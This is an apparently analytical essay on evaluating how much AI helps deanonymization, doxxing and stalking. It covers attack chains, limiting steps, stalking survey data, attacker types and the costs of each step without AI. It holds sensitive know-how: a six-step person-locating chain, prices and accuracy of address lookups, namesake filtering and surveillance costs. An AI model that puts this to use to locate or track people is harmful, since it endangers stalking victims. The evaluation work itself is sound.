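# Finding the limiting step when measuring how much AI helps deanonymization and stalking

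## Uplift, attack chains and limiting steps

Uplift evaluation is a kind of AI safety testing that estimates how much more harm people can do with an AI system than without one. Most established work concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons. A newer application concerns searches that try to work out who is behind a pseudonymous account, where that person lives and how to reach them. Journalists, debt collectors and police officers run such searches, and so do harassers and stalkers. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now do much of this work cheaply. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) paid $1 to $4 per profile for an AI agent that tried to put a real name to an anonymous account.

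A model can be very good at one part of a search while the amount of harm stays roughly the same. In a test reported in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, generated simulated social media posts from several platforms and had models work out which accounts belonged to the same person. A human analyst would need about 2.5 hours just to read the median sample, which ran to about 37,000 words. Claude Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes on average. The posts were artificial, and Anthropic treats the results as suggestive only. If the speed does carry over to real accounts, this part of the work becomes at least thirteen times faster, but the timing alone can't show whether a stalker would find thirteen times as many people, a few more, or the same one person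 slightly sooner. That depends on what else the stalker has to do and what limited them before.

### What uplift means

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI system than with the best tools available without it. Someone who wants a stranger's address can already use search engines and people-search sites, which are commercial services that show or sell a named person's address, phone number and relatives' names. If an evaluator compares an attacker who has a model with an attacker who has no tools, they will credit the model with work that a people-search site would have done.

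Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company found and shut down on its own platform, defines uplift more loosely as "the AI capability boost, or how much more harm was caused" with AI than without. This definition combines two rather different quantities. An evaluator can measure a capability boost at a single step in a laboratory, but the extra harm happens to people at the end of a whole sequence of steps. Most of the difficulty lies in estimating that harm from the capability boost.

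There are two published ways of dividing uplift into parts. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), written for Google DeepMind about computer intrusions, separates capability uplift, where AI improves skills enough for more people to launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. Anthropic's threat intelligence team looks at speed, scale and depth instead. It doesn't define the three words separately, and the closest it comes is saying that attackers can operate faster and "across a broader and deeper surface area".

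Speed and scale together are roughly what DeepMind means by throughput. Depth has no exact equivalent. It seems to mean how far an attacker gets into each target. In a search for a person, that would be how much the attacker learns, which might be only a town and an employer, or might also include the street, the partner's name and the hours of an evening class. Anthropic's scheme has no separate axis for capability, although Anthropic argues in the same document that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

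Which division is more useful depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to expose hundreds of political opponents cares mostly about scale. Scale does not help someone looking for a former partner who has moved away, because they have only one target. They might instead gain the ability to do a search they could not do before, more detail, or speed if the partner keeps moving.

Some recorded cases don't fit neatly into either scheme. Anthropic describes a single French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude to build a search engine for exposing people. The hacktivist filled it with tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data and put it on the dark web, where visitors could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. In DeepMind's terms this is both capability uplift, because one person did a team's engineering work, and throughput uplift. But the search engine also made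 searching much easier for visitors, who didn't use a model themselves.

Automation is also a poor measure of uplift. A demonstration looks more alarming when it has more automated steps, meaning steps that an AI model can carry out largely by itself. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate axes, with good reason, since several of the most serious intrusions it found came from operations in which a human directed every step.

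### Deanonymization, doxxing, stalking and OSINT

People use these words loosely and sometimes interchangeably. Looking at what the attacker starts with and what they want to end up with helps tell them apart.

Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account or an anonymized record to a real person. The attacker starts with traces, such as a few years of forum comments. Lermen and colleagues divide the task into profiling the anonymous person from their posts and then matching the profile to a known identity. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that combine scattered details, none of which identifies anyone alone, with public evidence.

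Doxxing means publishing someone's identifying or contact details without consent, usually to invite harassment. A doxxer may start with a name that is already public or with a pseudonymous account, which they have to deanonymize first. They want to put up a public post, and other people then do most of the harassing.

Stalking is the repeated, unwanted pursuit of a particular person, by following, watching or contacting them, in a way that makes them afraid. The stalker often starts with the victim's name, and sometimes much more, and wants continuing access to the victim. Hartzog and Selinger (2013), in *Obscurity*, objected to the casual phrase "Facebook stalking" because it makes looking at profiles sound as serious as a crime. An evaluator who counts successful lookups and reports them as stalking makes the same mistake.

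OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is the collection and analysis of publicly available information. It is a method that can be used for any of these harms or for none of them.

The starting point also sets the direction of the search. Lermen and colleagues studied three settings: going from an account to a real identity (their example is doxxing), going from a known identity to an unknown pseudonymous account (their example is a stalker who already has a victim in mind), and linking pseudonymous accounts to each other. The settings pose different technical problems, so a good score in one direction is weak evidence about the other.

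### The six steps of a search for a person

An attack chain is the ordered list of steps an attacker must complete to cause the harm. Rodriguez and colleagues use a standard seven-stage chain for cyberattacks, which runs from reconnaissance through exploitation to the attacker's final objective. Most of its middle stages are about getting software onto a machine and have no counterpart in a search for a person. A generic chain for deanonymization, doxxing and stalking looks more like this:

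1. Collect traces: gather the posts, photos, records and other material that might belong to the target.
2. Link them to a name.
3. Find an address or contact, such as a home, a workplace, a phone number or an active account.
4. Confirm it is the right person.
5. Keep the location current, as people move house, change jobs and travel.
6. Act on it: publish the details, send the messages, turn up at the door.

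Few attackers need all six.

| Case | The attacker starts with | The attacker wants | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deanonymization alone | A pseudonymous account | A name | Collect, link, confirm |
| Doxxing a pseudonymous critic | A pseudonymous account | A public post with contact details | Collect, link, find a contact, act; confirming is optional |
| Doxxing a public figure | A name | A public post with contact details | Find a contact, act; confirming is optional |
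| Stalking by a stranger | A pseudonymous account | Continuing access | All six |
| Stalking a former partner who has moved | A name and a shared history | Continuing access | Find a contact, confirm, keep current, act |
| Stalking a former partner who has not moved | An address | Continuing access | Keep current, act |
| Finding a victim's hidden account | A name | A way to watch or reach them online | Collect, link in reverse, confirm, act |

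A doxxer can skip confirming the target's identity and still cause harm, because if the posted name is wrong, a stranger gets harassed, whereas a stalker who picks the wrong house has usually failed. Doxxing and stalking also differ in how long the location must be kept current. A doxxer needs an address that is correct on the day of the post, while a stalker may need to know where someone will be on a later date.

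Three measures describe how well a method gets through linking and confirming, but they don't cover the later steps. Suppose an evaluator tries a method on 100 pseudonymous accounts, and only 50 of the owners have left enough material for anyone to identify them. The base rate, the share of targets who can be correctly identified at all, is 50%. The method names an owner for 40 accounts and gets 36 right. Its precision, the share of its identifications that are correct, is 90%. Its recall, the share of identifiable targets that it identifies correctly, is 36 out of 50, or 72%.

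The military's own chain (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) is a useful comparison. In Anthropic's account, finding means identifying a target and building a picture of who they are, and fixing means pinning them to a place and time. Together these cover roughly the first four steps of a search for a person, and tracking corresponds to keeping the location current. Anthropic's tests explore finding and fixing with posts and photographs. Photographs will matter more as evaluators turn to multimodal agents, AI systems that work with images, audio or video as well as text and use tools over many steps. Anthropic leaves precise, near-real-time location in battlefield settings to future research.

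### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection people have when facts about them are public but hard to find and combine. The phrase goes back to a 1989 US Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, about access to a rap sheet, a compilation of one person's criminal records. According to Hartzog and Selinger, the Court recognized a privacy interest in information that was technically public but took an unrealistic amount of time and effort to obtain.

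To show how such protection wears away, the data scientist Hilary Mason (2013) imagined someone running a background check before a date. The records were always equally public, but the check would have taken days of work when they sat in paper files across some 20,000 US municipalities. Online state databases cut that to hours, and websites that republish police mugshots cut it to seconds.

Practical obscurity depends on the effort a search takes, which differs between searchers. In *On the Right to Obscurity*, Hartzog defines personal information as obscure when it is difficult "for some people to obtain or correctly interpret". Hartzog and Selinger concede that competent and determined searchers could always find such information, while the effort deterred less committed ones. In *Big Data in Small Hands*, Hartzog and Selinger (2013) warned that this would change once powerful data tools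 became easy to use.

Recent AI research makes the same argument about cost. Lermen and colleagues stress that their models exploit the same signals a skilled investigator would recognize, but at lower cost. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), agents answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. A Chinese press account, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), puts the cost at $16 for the agents and nearly $300 for the investigators.

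How much a price drop like that matters depends on the attacker's other costs. Suppose success is worth *v* to an attacker and an attempt costs *c*, counting money, time and risk. The attacker goes ahead when *v* > *c*. If the search were the only cost and it fell from $300 to $16, the new attackers would be people who value success at between $16 and $300. Those who value it more would already have gone ahead. But *c* also includes the later steps in the chain. If traveling to the victim's city and risking arrest are equivalent to another $5,000 in cost, the total falls from $5,300 to $5,016, about 5%, which will change few people's minds. A doxxer who posts anonymously from home has almost none of those later costs, so the same saving could matter a great deal.

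### The limiting step

The limiting step is the step whose improvement would most increase completed attacks. Economists call it the binding constraint.

Laundry works the same way. If a household's washing machine takes 30 minutes and its dryer takes 60, it gets one dry load an hour on a busy day. With a 5-minute washing machine, it would still get one dry load an hour, and wet clothes would pile up waiting for the dryer. A 40-minute dryer would raise the rate to 1.5 loads an hour. Once the dryer takes less than 30 minutes, the original 30-minute washing machine becomes the limit, and an even faster dryer adds nothing.

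A lone attacker differs from the laundry because the same person does every step, so time saved on one step can be used on another. If each target takes ten hours and linking takes eight of them, a model that cuts linking time to zero lets the attacker get through five times as many targets. If linking takes only one of the ten hours, the attacker gets through about 11% more. An attacker with plenty of time might still lack the skill to link an account or the nerve to turn up at a door, and someone with a single target can't use the saved time to reach more victims. The limiting step therefore depends on the attacker and the harm they are pursuing, and it can change when the tools change.

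The limiting step is also a narrower idea than the bottleneck in Rodriguez and colleagues. They used incident records and a survey of experts to find stages that present "significant hurdles for the attacker". A chain can have several such hurdles, and lowering one adds few completed attacks if most attackers still fail at the next.

An evaluator who can run only one careful trial must therefore choose between testing the automated step and testing the limiting step, unless the two are the same, as they will be for some attackers. Models do well on the automated step and a clean score is within reach, but doing well there may add few completed attacks. The limiting step is closer to the harm, but testing it may involve things a laboratory can't easily or ethically reproduce, and a model may turn out to contribute nothing to it. Tests of defenses have a similar problem. In *AgentDoxx* (2026),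 which covered 15 model configurations and 822 synthetic interview transcripts, a defense could look effective at the stage where researchers evaluated it while identifying information still leaked at another.

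## Choosing the harm and the attacker to measure

An evaluator has to decide whose attack to study before looking for the limiting step. Suppose two men have the same model. One is a husband whose wife left last month. He knows her sister's address, her car and the school their children attend. The other has spent a year reading an anonymous woman's posts but doesn't know her name. A model that links accounts to names wouldn't help the husband, but it might provide what the second man is missing. Averaging the model's effect over both men would hide this difference.

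### Who the stalkers are

The most detailed figures on stalking come from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supplemental Victimization Survey (SVS)*, which the bureau ran in 2006, 2016 and 2019. The Office on Violence Against Women (2022) reported the 2019 results to Congress. About 105,000 people aged 16 or older completed the questionnaire. The bureau counted people as victims if, in the past 12 months, they had experienced repeated unwanted contact or behavior that made them fear for their own or someone else's safety, caused them substantial emotional distress, or would have frightened a reasonable person. By this definition, 3.4 million people were victims, or 1.3% of residents in that age group. The 2019 figures predate ChatGPT by three years, so they describe stalking before attackers had capable language models.

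The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, also asks about stalking over people's whole lives. The CDC's *Stalking*, a public information page, defines it as a pattern of unwanted harassing or threatening tactics that causes fear or safety concerns. The CDC's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (NISVS, 2025) gives the agency's newest estimate, based on 2023/2024 data, that 22.5% of women and 9.7% of men have experienced stalking at some point. According to the CDC's *NISVS Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency significantly revised its questions and methods for that round, so comparisons with earlier rounds are risky.

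The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Crime Survey for England and Wales, in which interviewers visit people at home. The ONS defines stalking as two or more incidents causing distress, fear or alarm, such as threatening messages, following, or loitering outside a home or workplace. ONS (2024) estimated that 1.5 million people aged 16 and over were victims in the year to March 2024.

The table compares these figures with an older CDC breakdown for women, from the CDC's *2016/2017 Report on Stalking*.

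| Who the stalker was | US, all victims, past year (2019) | US, female victims, lifetime (2016/2017) | England and Wales, all victims, past year (to March 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former partner | 25% | 43% | 21% |
| Other relative | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Acquaintance | 38% | 41% | no figure |
| Stranger | 18% | 19% | no figure |
| Victim could not say | 14% | no figure | no figure |

The lifetime column adds up to more than 100% because some women had more than one stalker. The share of strangers was just under a fifth in both US surveys, although their questions differed. In the 2019 survey, 67% of victims knew their stalker in some way.

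All of these categories describe the relationship as the victim saw it, which is an imperfect guide to what the stalker knew. A man who sees a woman at work in a shop every day may be a stranger to her, but he already knows her face, her workplace and her rough schedule. So we can't read the 18% as the share of stalkers who start from nothing. The share who start from a pseudonymous account must be smaller still, and none of these surveys measures it.

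An evaluator who relied on court records would picture a very different typical attacker. Thompson (2020), in *Stalking analysis reveals domestic abuse link*, reported that 84% of a random sample of cases handled by prosecutors in England and Wales involved a complaint against an ex-partner. That is about four times the share of partners and ex-partners in the Crime Survey. Victims may be more willing to report an ex-partner, police may find it easier to charge a named suspect, and these cases may be more serious. Surveys are therefore a better starting point for modeling typical stalking.

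### What stalkers do, and how often technology is involved

The US survey separates traditional stalking from stalking with technology, and 47% of victims experienced both. Among victims of traditional stalking, 58% said the offender had followed or watched them, and 31% said the offender had waited for them somewhere. Among victims of stalking with technology, 66% had received unwanted calls, voice messages or texts, 32% said the offender had monitored them through social media, and 14% said the offender had tracked them with an electronic device or an app.

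About 955,000 victims, or 28% of the total, said the offender had harassed their friends or family for information about their whereabouts. This is the closest figure in the survey to a count of stalkers who lacked a location and wanted one. Friends and family know where someone is staying this week or when they finish work, which people-search sites usually don't show. This suggests that, in the six-step chain, what these stalkers wanted was closer to keeping the location current than to finding an address.

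Technology was involved in 80% of US stalking cases and 42% of those in England and Wales. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, since the US figure includes ordinary phone calls, while ONS counts "online methods". The US bureau also publishes a narrower figure for cyberstalking, 936,310 people, but it excludes every victim who received calls, voice messages or texts. Someone whose ex-partner tracked their car and also phoned them isn't counted, so the figure greatly understates the number of people stalked by digital means.

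Stalkers are most likely to be partners when the stalking is both online and offline. In the Office on Violence Against Women figures, partners account for 35% of cases that combine traditional and technological stalking and 18% of cases that use technology alone. Janickyj (2026) found a similar pattern in the Crime Survey for 2012/13 to 2019/20. There, 32% of cyberstalking victims had a domestic stalker, compared with 69% of victims of cyber-enabled stalking, the usual British term for an offline crime that technology assists.

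The latest trend in stalking shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of AI, because it's unclear how much of the rise is real. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) puts stalking in the year to March 2025 at 1.4 million people, or 2.9% of those aged 16 and over. For the following year, the Home Office's *Biggest shake-up of stalking laws in over a decade* (2026) gives 1.9 million, or 3.9%. But ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* for the year to June 2026 warns that questionnaire changes probably affected the survey's domestic abuse estimates for that same year. The warning mentions only domestic abuse, but respondents answer the stalking questions in the same self-completion part of the interview, so the changes may have affected the stalking estimates too.

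Police records are worse because recorded stalking offences in England and Wales rose about 45-fold between the years ending March 2015 and March 2024, while the survey rate stayed fairly flat. ONS attributes the rise to changes in recording and counting, and to victims being more willing to come forward.

### What abusive partners already have

For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed and colleagues spoke to 89 people in New York City, 39 survivors of partner abuse and 50 professionals who work with survivors, about how abusers use technology. Many of the attacks they described took very little technical skill. The researchers call the typical attacker a "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface), someone who gets into the victim's phone or account and then uses the same screens and buttons as the victim. The abuser may have set up the phone, may pay for the contract, or may demand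 the password.

Tseng and colleagues (2020), in *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, studied attackers through five online forums where people discussed monitoring a partner. Some methods needed physical access to the partner's devices, and others worked from a distance. Forum users also suggested coercion, deception and hiring an investigator. Many said they suspected infidelity. It isn't possible to tell from a post whether its writer went on to spy on anyone.

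*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) draws on this literature to list 28 methods that abusive partners use. The list includes reverse lookup directories, but most of the other methods depend on access to devices and accounts, on tracking equipment, or on ordinary communication platforms. The list doesn't record how often abusers use each method, but it gives little reason to think that finding the victim is their usual problem. Science News' *How Computer Science Can Help Abuse Survivors* (2026) describes the work of computer scientist Nicola Dell, who studies attackers who can get around many security precautions because they know their targets so well.

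For a partner who still has this access, the best tool without AI is often the victim's own phone, which gives a live location that no search of public records can match. A model's help with searching would therefore give this attacker close to zero uplift, however well the model does on a benchmark. The model might help in other ways, such as with spyware. Some of the forum questions that Prakash and colleagues collected seemed to come from would-be abusers, and the example they print is about phone spyware.

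A former partner whose victim has fled loses access once the victim has a new phone and address, but their knowledge lasts much longer, because the victim probably has the same relatives, profession and hobbies as before. Some ex-partners never lose contact, since a court may require the victim to hand over the children every second weekend. In 2006, about one in seven US stalking victims said they had moved because of the stalking. That share is a very rough ceiling on how often a stalker has to find a new home address, because it covers every type of stalker and some of them will have learned the new address from a mutual friend.

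### Five attackers

The surveys cover stalking by individuals. They contain little data on groups that publish many people's details, and no useful data on governments. Among victims of stalking with technology, 29% reported the survey item closest to doxxing, but that item also covers posting private photographs and rumors, and threatening to post. An evaluator therefore needs to include some attackers that the population data don't describe.

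| Attacker | What they know at the start | Steps that remain | What usually stops the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former partner | Name, face, relatives, workplace, habits; often passwords or a shared account | With access: act. After the victim has fled: find a contact, keep current, act | Police or court action; the victim moving and closing off accounts; relatives refusing to talk |
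| Acquaintance | Name, face, and a place such as an office, school or street | Sometimes find a home address; keep current, act | An employer, school or police force stepping in; fear of exposure among people they both know |
| Stranger fixated on one person | Either a public name and face, or only a pseudonymous account | From a name: find a contact, confirm, keep current, act. From an account: all six | Failing to identify or find the person; distance; fear of arrest; losing interest |
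| Online group that doxxes many | A list of accounts or names, and a shared grievance | Collect, link and find a contact for each target, then publish | Hours of work per target; platforms removing posts; members drifting away |
| State or commercial surveillance unit | Bought, leaked or legally compelled data, often with names attached | Link records across sources, confirm, keep current, act | Analysts' time; budgets; legal limits; the political cost of getting caught |

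The last column is mostly judgment. Victim surveys reach only people whose stalker got far enough for them to notice, and no survey counts the people who wanted to find someone and gave up. Evaluators most need data on this uncounted group, because uplift consists largely of attempts that would have failed or never started without AI.

Even so, the rows differ enough to affect the choice of test. Faster linking matters to a doxxing group because it repeats the work for every target. A surveillance unit also has many targets, but it may already have a list of names from a phone company or a border agency, in which case its analysts spend their time reading and checking. The acquaintance gains least from identification because they already know the victim's name.

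"Stranger fixated on one person" covers two kinds of attacker, and an evaluator should pick one. Results for someone obsessed with an anonymous writer would overstate the uplift for someone obsessed with a television presenter, whose name, face and workplace are already public.

### Two killings that followed a lookup

On October 15, 1999, Liam Youens shot Amy Boyer as she left work in Nashua, New Hampshire, and then killed himself. Youens had fixated on her since their school days and had written online about killing her. Her mother sued the internet-based investigation company he had paid, and in 2003 the New Hampshire Supreme Court described in its ruling how he had found her workplace. He first contacted the company on July 29, and it first sent him birth dates for several women named Amy Boyer, none of them the right one. Youens then gave the company her home address, which he already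 knew, to improve the search. It later sold him her Social Security number and, on September 8, her work address. A subcontractor had got the work address by telephoning Boyer and lying about the reason for the call.

Finding the victim's workplace address was plausibly the limiting step. Youens had been obsessed for years without attacking, he kept paying until he had the address, and he used it within weeks. But he had her home address from the start and they lived in the same city, so he could have watched her house or followed her car. The purchases took 41 days, and he then waited another 37 days with everything he needed, so an instant search would have removed at most the first delay. It might not have removed even that, because the company got the workplace address by deceiving the victim, and a better search of existing records may not have found it.

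The Salas case is clearer. On July 19, 2020, Roy Den Hollander, a lawyer who had argued a case before the federal judge Esther Salas, went to her home in New Jersey dressed as a delivery driver. He shot and killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. Salas was in the basement and was not hurt. She later said he had compiled a dossier on the family that included their address and church. Investigators also linked him to the killing of a rival lawyer at home in California eight days earlier.

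Den Hollander needed the judge's address, but finding it was probably not the limiting step. He began with her full name and profession, and addresses of named homeowners were already easy to find, so a faster search would have saved him little time. He differed from other aggrieved litigants in his willingness to kill. He also believed he was dying of cancer, which would have weakened any fear of prison.

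Hiding judges' addresses may still be worthwhile. In 2022 Congress passed a law named after Daniel Anderl to help federal judges remove their addresses from public view. If an address takes ten minutes to find, cutting that to one minute changes almost nothing, but raising it to several weeks might stop an attacker. Evidence that an attacker needed the address is therefore much better evidence that hiding it would help than that AI would provide uplift by finding it faster.

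Neither killer was a complete stranger to the victim, and neither had to link a pseudonymous account to a name, which is the step that current models automate most impressively. Both cases are also famous partly because a lookup came first, so an evaluator can't use them to estimate how often lookups lead to violence.

### Why rare attackers can matter most

The attackers who cause the most harm overall may not be the ones who cause the most additional harm with AI. Partners probably account for much of the most serious stalking. In the US survey, 67% of victims stalked both traditionally and with technology feared death or physical harm, compared with 30% of those stalked only with technology. Victims in the first group were also about twice as likely to have been stalked by a partner. But if most partners can already find their victims, better search tools won't add much to that harm.

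An example with invented rates shows how a group's share of the violence can differ from its share of the increase. Suppose that of 1,000 stalking cases, 250 are by partners and 180 by strangers, roughly as in the 2019 survey, and that 4% of the partner cases and 1% of the stranger cases end in serious violence. That gives 10 violent partner cases and 1.8 violent stranger cases, so strangers are responsible for 15% of the violence in the two groups. If better searching raises the number of violent partner cases by 2% and doubles the number of violent stranger cases, partners add 0.2 cases and strangers add 1.8, which is 90% of the increase.

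The result depends heavily on the 2%. If it were 20%, partners would add 2 cases and overtake strangers. So the number of former partners who have lost track of their victims, and would be violent if they found them, is one of the most important unknowns. It would be a mistake to leave partners out of an evaluation just because most of them already have access.

Strangers also matter more for the most extreme harms because there are so many of them. Most people have only a few former partners, while a million people may know the name of a judge or a popular streamer. If one in a million would go to the house with a weapon once they had the address, the expected number of such visitors is one. That person may well give up if finding the address takes skill and patience. Doxxing creates a similar risk because the person who posts the address doesn't have to be violent. If 100,000 people read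 the post and each has a one-in-a-million chance of acting on it, there is about a 10% chance that somebody does.

An evaluator therefore has to choose between harms as well as attackers. Someone advising a domestic violence shelter would study a former partner who knows the victim's relatives and habits but not her new address, and would count correct current locations. For a platform that hosts anonymous political writers, it would be better to study a stranger or group that starts from an account, and to count correct names and contact details. In both cases the evaluator should write down the attacker's starting knowledge, skills, budget and deadline before running a model, because generous assumptions about any of these can change which step is limiting.

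## Pricing each step without AI

Once an evaluator has settled on an attacker, they need to know what that person would have paid without a model and how often they would have failed. If an attempt costs *c* and works with probability *p*, an attacker who can keep moving on to new targets pays an average of *c*/*p* per success, so a $10 report that gives the right address 70% of the time costs about $14 per correct address. An attacker with a single target can't average out failures this way. If the records don't contain her new address, buying the same report again won't help, and the attacker has to switch to something slower, such as hiring an investigator or pestering her relatives.

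### What an address costs

Finding a home address has the best-documented price of any step in the chain, because data brokers sell addresses openly. Data brokers, which include people-search sites, are businesses that gather and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with.

Sherman (2023), in *People Search Data Brokers, Stalking, and ‘Publicly Available Information’ Carve-Outs*, lists what Amy Boyer's killer paid in 1999 for information about her: $20 for her date of birth, $45 for her Social Security number, $30 for a search that returned the home address he already had, and $109 for her workplace. The company refunded an earlier $109 workplace search that found nothing. More than half of the $204 total went to finding her workplace, the only one of these facts that wasn't in a database.

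Prices then fell. *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013) reported that most public-records searches cost $3 to $10 and some were free. A decade later, Sherman found records for as little as $0.95 each, or $3.40 a search for customers who paid a monthly fee. Proton's *What people finder sites know about you* describes a month of unlimited reports for $28. Proton also found that the free previews were mostly accurate enough to locate someone, though it sells privacy software and has a reason to make these sites look alarming.

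A subscription suits an attacker with many targets. *Brokered Violence* (Adler, Kadri and Sharma, 2025) reports that the man police arrested for shooting two Minnesota lawmakers and their spouses in June 2025 had compiled dossiers on 45 legislators for less than the price of a tank of gas. A $28 subscription spread over 45 people comes to 62 cents each. Marketing lists are even cheaper. *Cybercasing 2.0* (2018) describes buying 5,000 entries from a list of brides at $0.20 each, but such a list is no use to someone looking for one particular woman.

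A model that finds a listed address for free saves the attacker between $0 and $28, plus a few minutes. These are all American prices, though, so an evaluator studying an attacker in Germany or Japan can't use them.

### How often the address is right

The best accuracy tests come from medical researchers, who buy address histories to work out what pollution people lived near. Ish, Daniel and colleagues (2025) sent a commercial records vendor the details of 50,884 women in the Sister Study, a long-running US study of breast cancer. The vendor found 93.5% of them. When 823 of the women checked their own histories, 94.6% of the addresses were correct to the street number. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 12% of lookups would fail.

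This figure is optimistic for a stalker. The researchers gave the vendor each woman's full name, date of birth, phone number and a known address, which is more than most strangers have. They also checked the vendor's records of where the women had lived before joining the study, whereas a stalker wants to know where someone lives now. The vendor returned about ten addresses per woman, and the researchers had to remove duplicates, business addresses and addresses from outside the study period. Dates were less reliable than places. The women confirmed only 75% of the dates on which they had supposedly left an address, so a buyer could easily mistake an old home for a current one.

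Paying for a better service improves accuracy somewhat. *Assessment of Residential History Generation Using a Public-Record Database* (Wheeler and Wang, 2015) compared two levels of service from a single vendor. The basic service matched 72% of detailed addresses, and the enhanced service matched 87%.

Coverage on consumer sites looks high too. Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* looked up 32 volunteers on 13 popular people-search sites in 2023 and found 379 profiles, about 12 per person. But it excluded people who had very common surnames or had moved in the previous two years. They would be the hardest to find, and they include victims who have just fled.

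Other facts in the reports are much less reliable than addresses. University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out* reports that Lageson and Stewart compared people's real criminal records with commercial background checks, including the unregulated kind that people-search sites sell. More than half the participants had at least one charge on their reports that wasn't theirs, and about 90% had at least one real charge missing. Mismatched data was one cause of the missing charges.

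### Telling namesakes apart

Buying a report is quick, but deciding whether it describes the right Jane Doe can take far longer. How long depends on what the attacker already knows. If *n* people share a name, and a randomly chosen namesake would fit the known facts with probabilities *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, about (*n* − 1) × *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … wrong candidates remain.

Suppose 400 Americans share the target's name. Knowing her age to within five years might rule out 13 in 14 of the others, leaving about 28. Knowing her state might rule out 49 in 50 of those, leaving an average of 0.6 other people, so the attacker will often be down to one person. This estimate assumes the facts are independent, but surnames cluster by region, so knowing the state may rule out fewer people. Sherman (2026) notes in *Dear Chatbots* that buyers often need an approximate age to separate two profiles with the same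 name. A former partner who knows the target's birthday can tell which profile is hers in seconds, but someone who has only guessed her age and region from forum posts can't.

Companies that remove people's details from broker sites also have to tell a customer's records from a stranger's, and their results give a rough measure of how hard that is. For *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025), He, Snyder and colleagues signed up 71 people with four services that remove personally identifiable information (PII). All the services required at least a full name, an email address and a city address, but only 41.1% of the records they found were about the customer. The sample was small and mostly students, and a removal company has little reason to be strict, since it loses nothing by deleting a stranger's record. Even so, the result is a reason not to count every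 record a search returns as a correct match.

Careful manual searching does better but still leaves many matches uncertain. For *Reengaging Rural Research Participants After Two Decades*, research assistants looked for 8,196 people who had taken part in a school-based study in North Carolina about 20 years earlier. They had full names, birth dates and old addresses, and most of the people they traced had never left the state. They traced 91.4%, but had medium or high confidence in only 76.7% of those matches, which is 70% of the people they looked for.

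The most reliable confirmation is a reply from the person. Hurwitz, Schmitt and Olsen (2017), in *Facilitating Development Research*, tried to reach 136 Chicago families six years after a study and counted a family as located only once a caregiver had replied and confirmed they were the right family. A part-time team of eight located 122. Each family took an average of 2 to 3 days of attempts, spread over about three weeks. More than half the located families answered within a week, while a quarter took over a month. The team reached most of the located families through contact details it already had on file.

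A university can ask people to call back, but a stalker usually can't do that without warning the target. A stalker might watch the house instead, which requires a trip and carries some risk. If the report cost $3.40 and the trip costs $200, checking the address accounts for nearly all the cost of finding the right one.

### Collecting and linking by hand

There is much less evidence about costs when someone starts with a pseudonymous account. Collecting the account's public posts is usually free but takes time, and reading them takes longer. In Anthropic's test with simulated accounts, reading 37,000 words was estimated to take 2.5 hours. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour, and at that rate the reading alone would cost $125.

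Estimates of how long a skilled person then needs to get from the posts to a name are largely guesswork. The nearest price is the nearly $300 for professional investigators in the 2026 profiling study by Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, but those investigators answered questions about consenting volunteers. A determined searcher may identify one account's owner in an evening and still not have identified another's after months. Two to sixty hours at $50 an hour gives a range of $100 to $3,000, which is a placeholder until someone times the work properly.

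Failure rates are just as uncertain. *Mitigation of Participant Loss to Follow-Up Using Facebook* provides the one useful figure for going the other way, from a known person to their social media account. Its researchers used names, email addresses and alternative contacts to look for women who had lost touch with a pregnancy study, and identified 48% of them. These women weren't hiding, and many presumably used their own names, so a search for a deliberately anonymous account should fail more often. Only 20 of the 113 women identified rejoined the study, so some of the other matches may have been wrong.

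The true figures are uncertain, but linking was slow and took skill, and an attacker without the skill had to hire somebody who might ask questions. A model could help far more with linking than with buying an address.

### Following someone's location

Bankston and Soltani wanted to know how much technology had cut the cost of following someone. They took *United States v. Jones*, in which police tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days, and estimated what federal agents would have spent on round-the-clock surveillance by other methods.

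The method in "Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" is simple enough for an evaluator to copy. The paper divides the average pay and benefits of an FBI agent, $130,962 a year, by 2,600 working hours to get about $50 an hour, then adds $5 an hour to run a car. For methods that need a device on the vehicle, it adds four agent-hours to fit and remove the device, and for GPS it also adds a monthly service fee of about $40. It bases the cost of phone location on the prices that carriers charged police in 2009. It leaves out equipment purchases and the time agents spend studying the results.

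| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | $33,600 |
| Two agents in one car | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper, followed by one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
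| Phone location from the carrier | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

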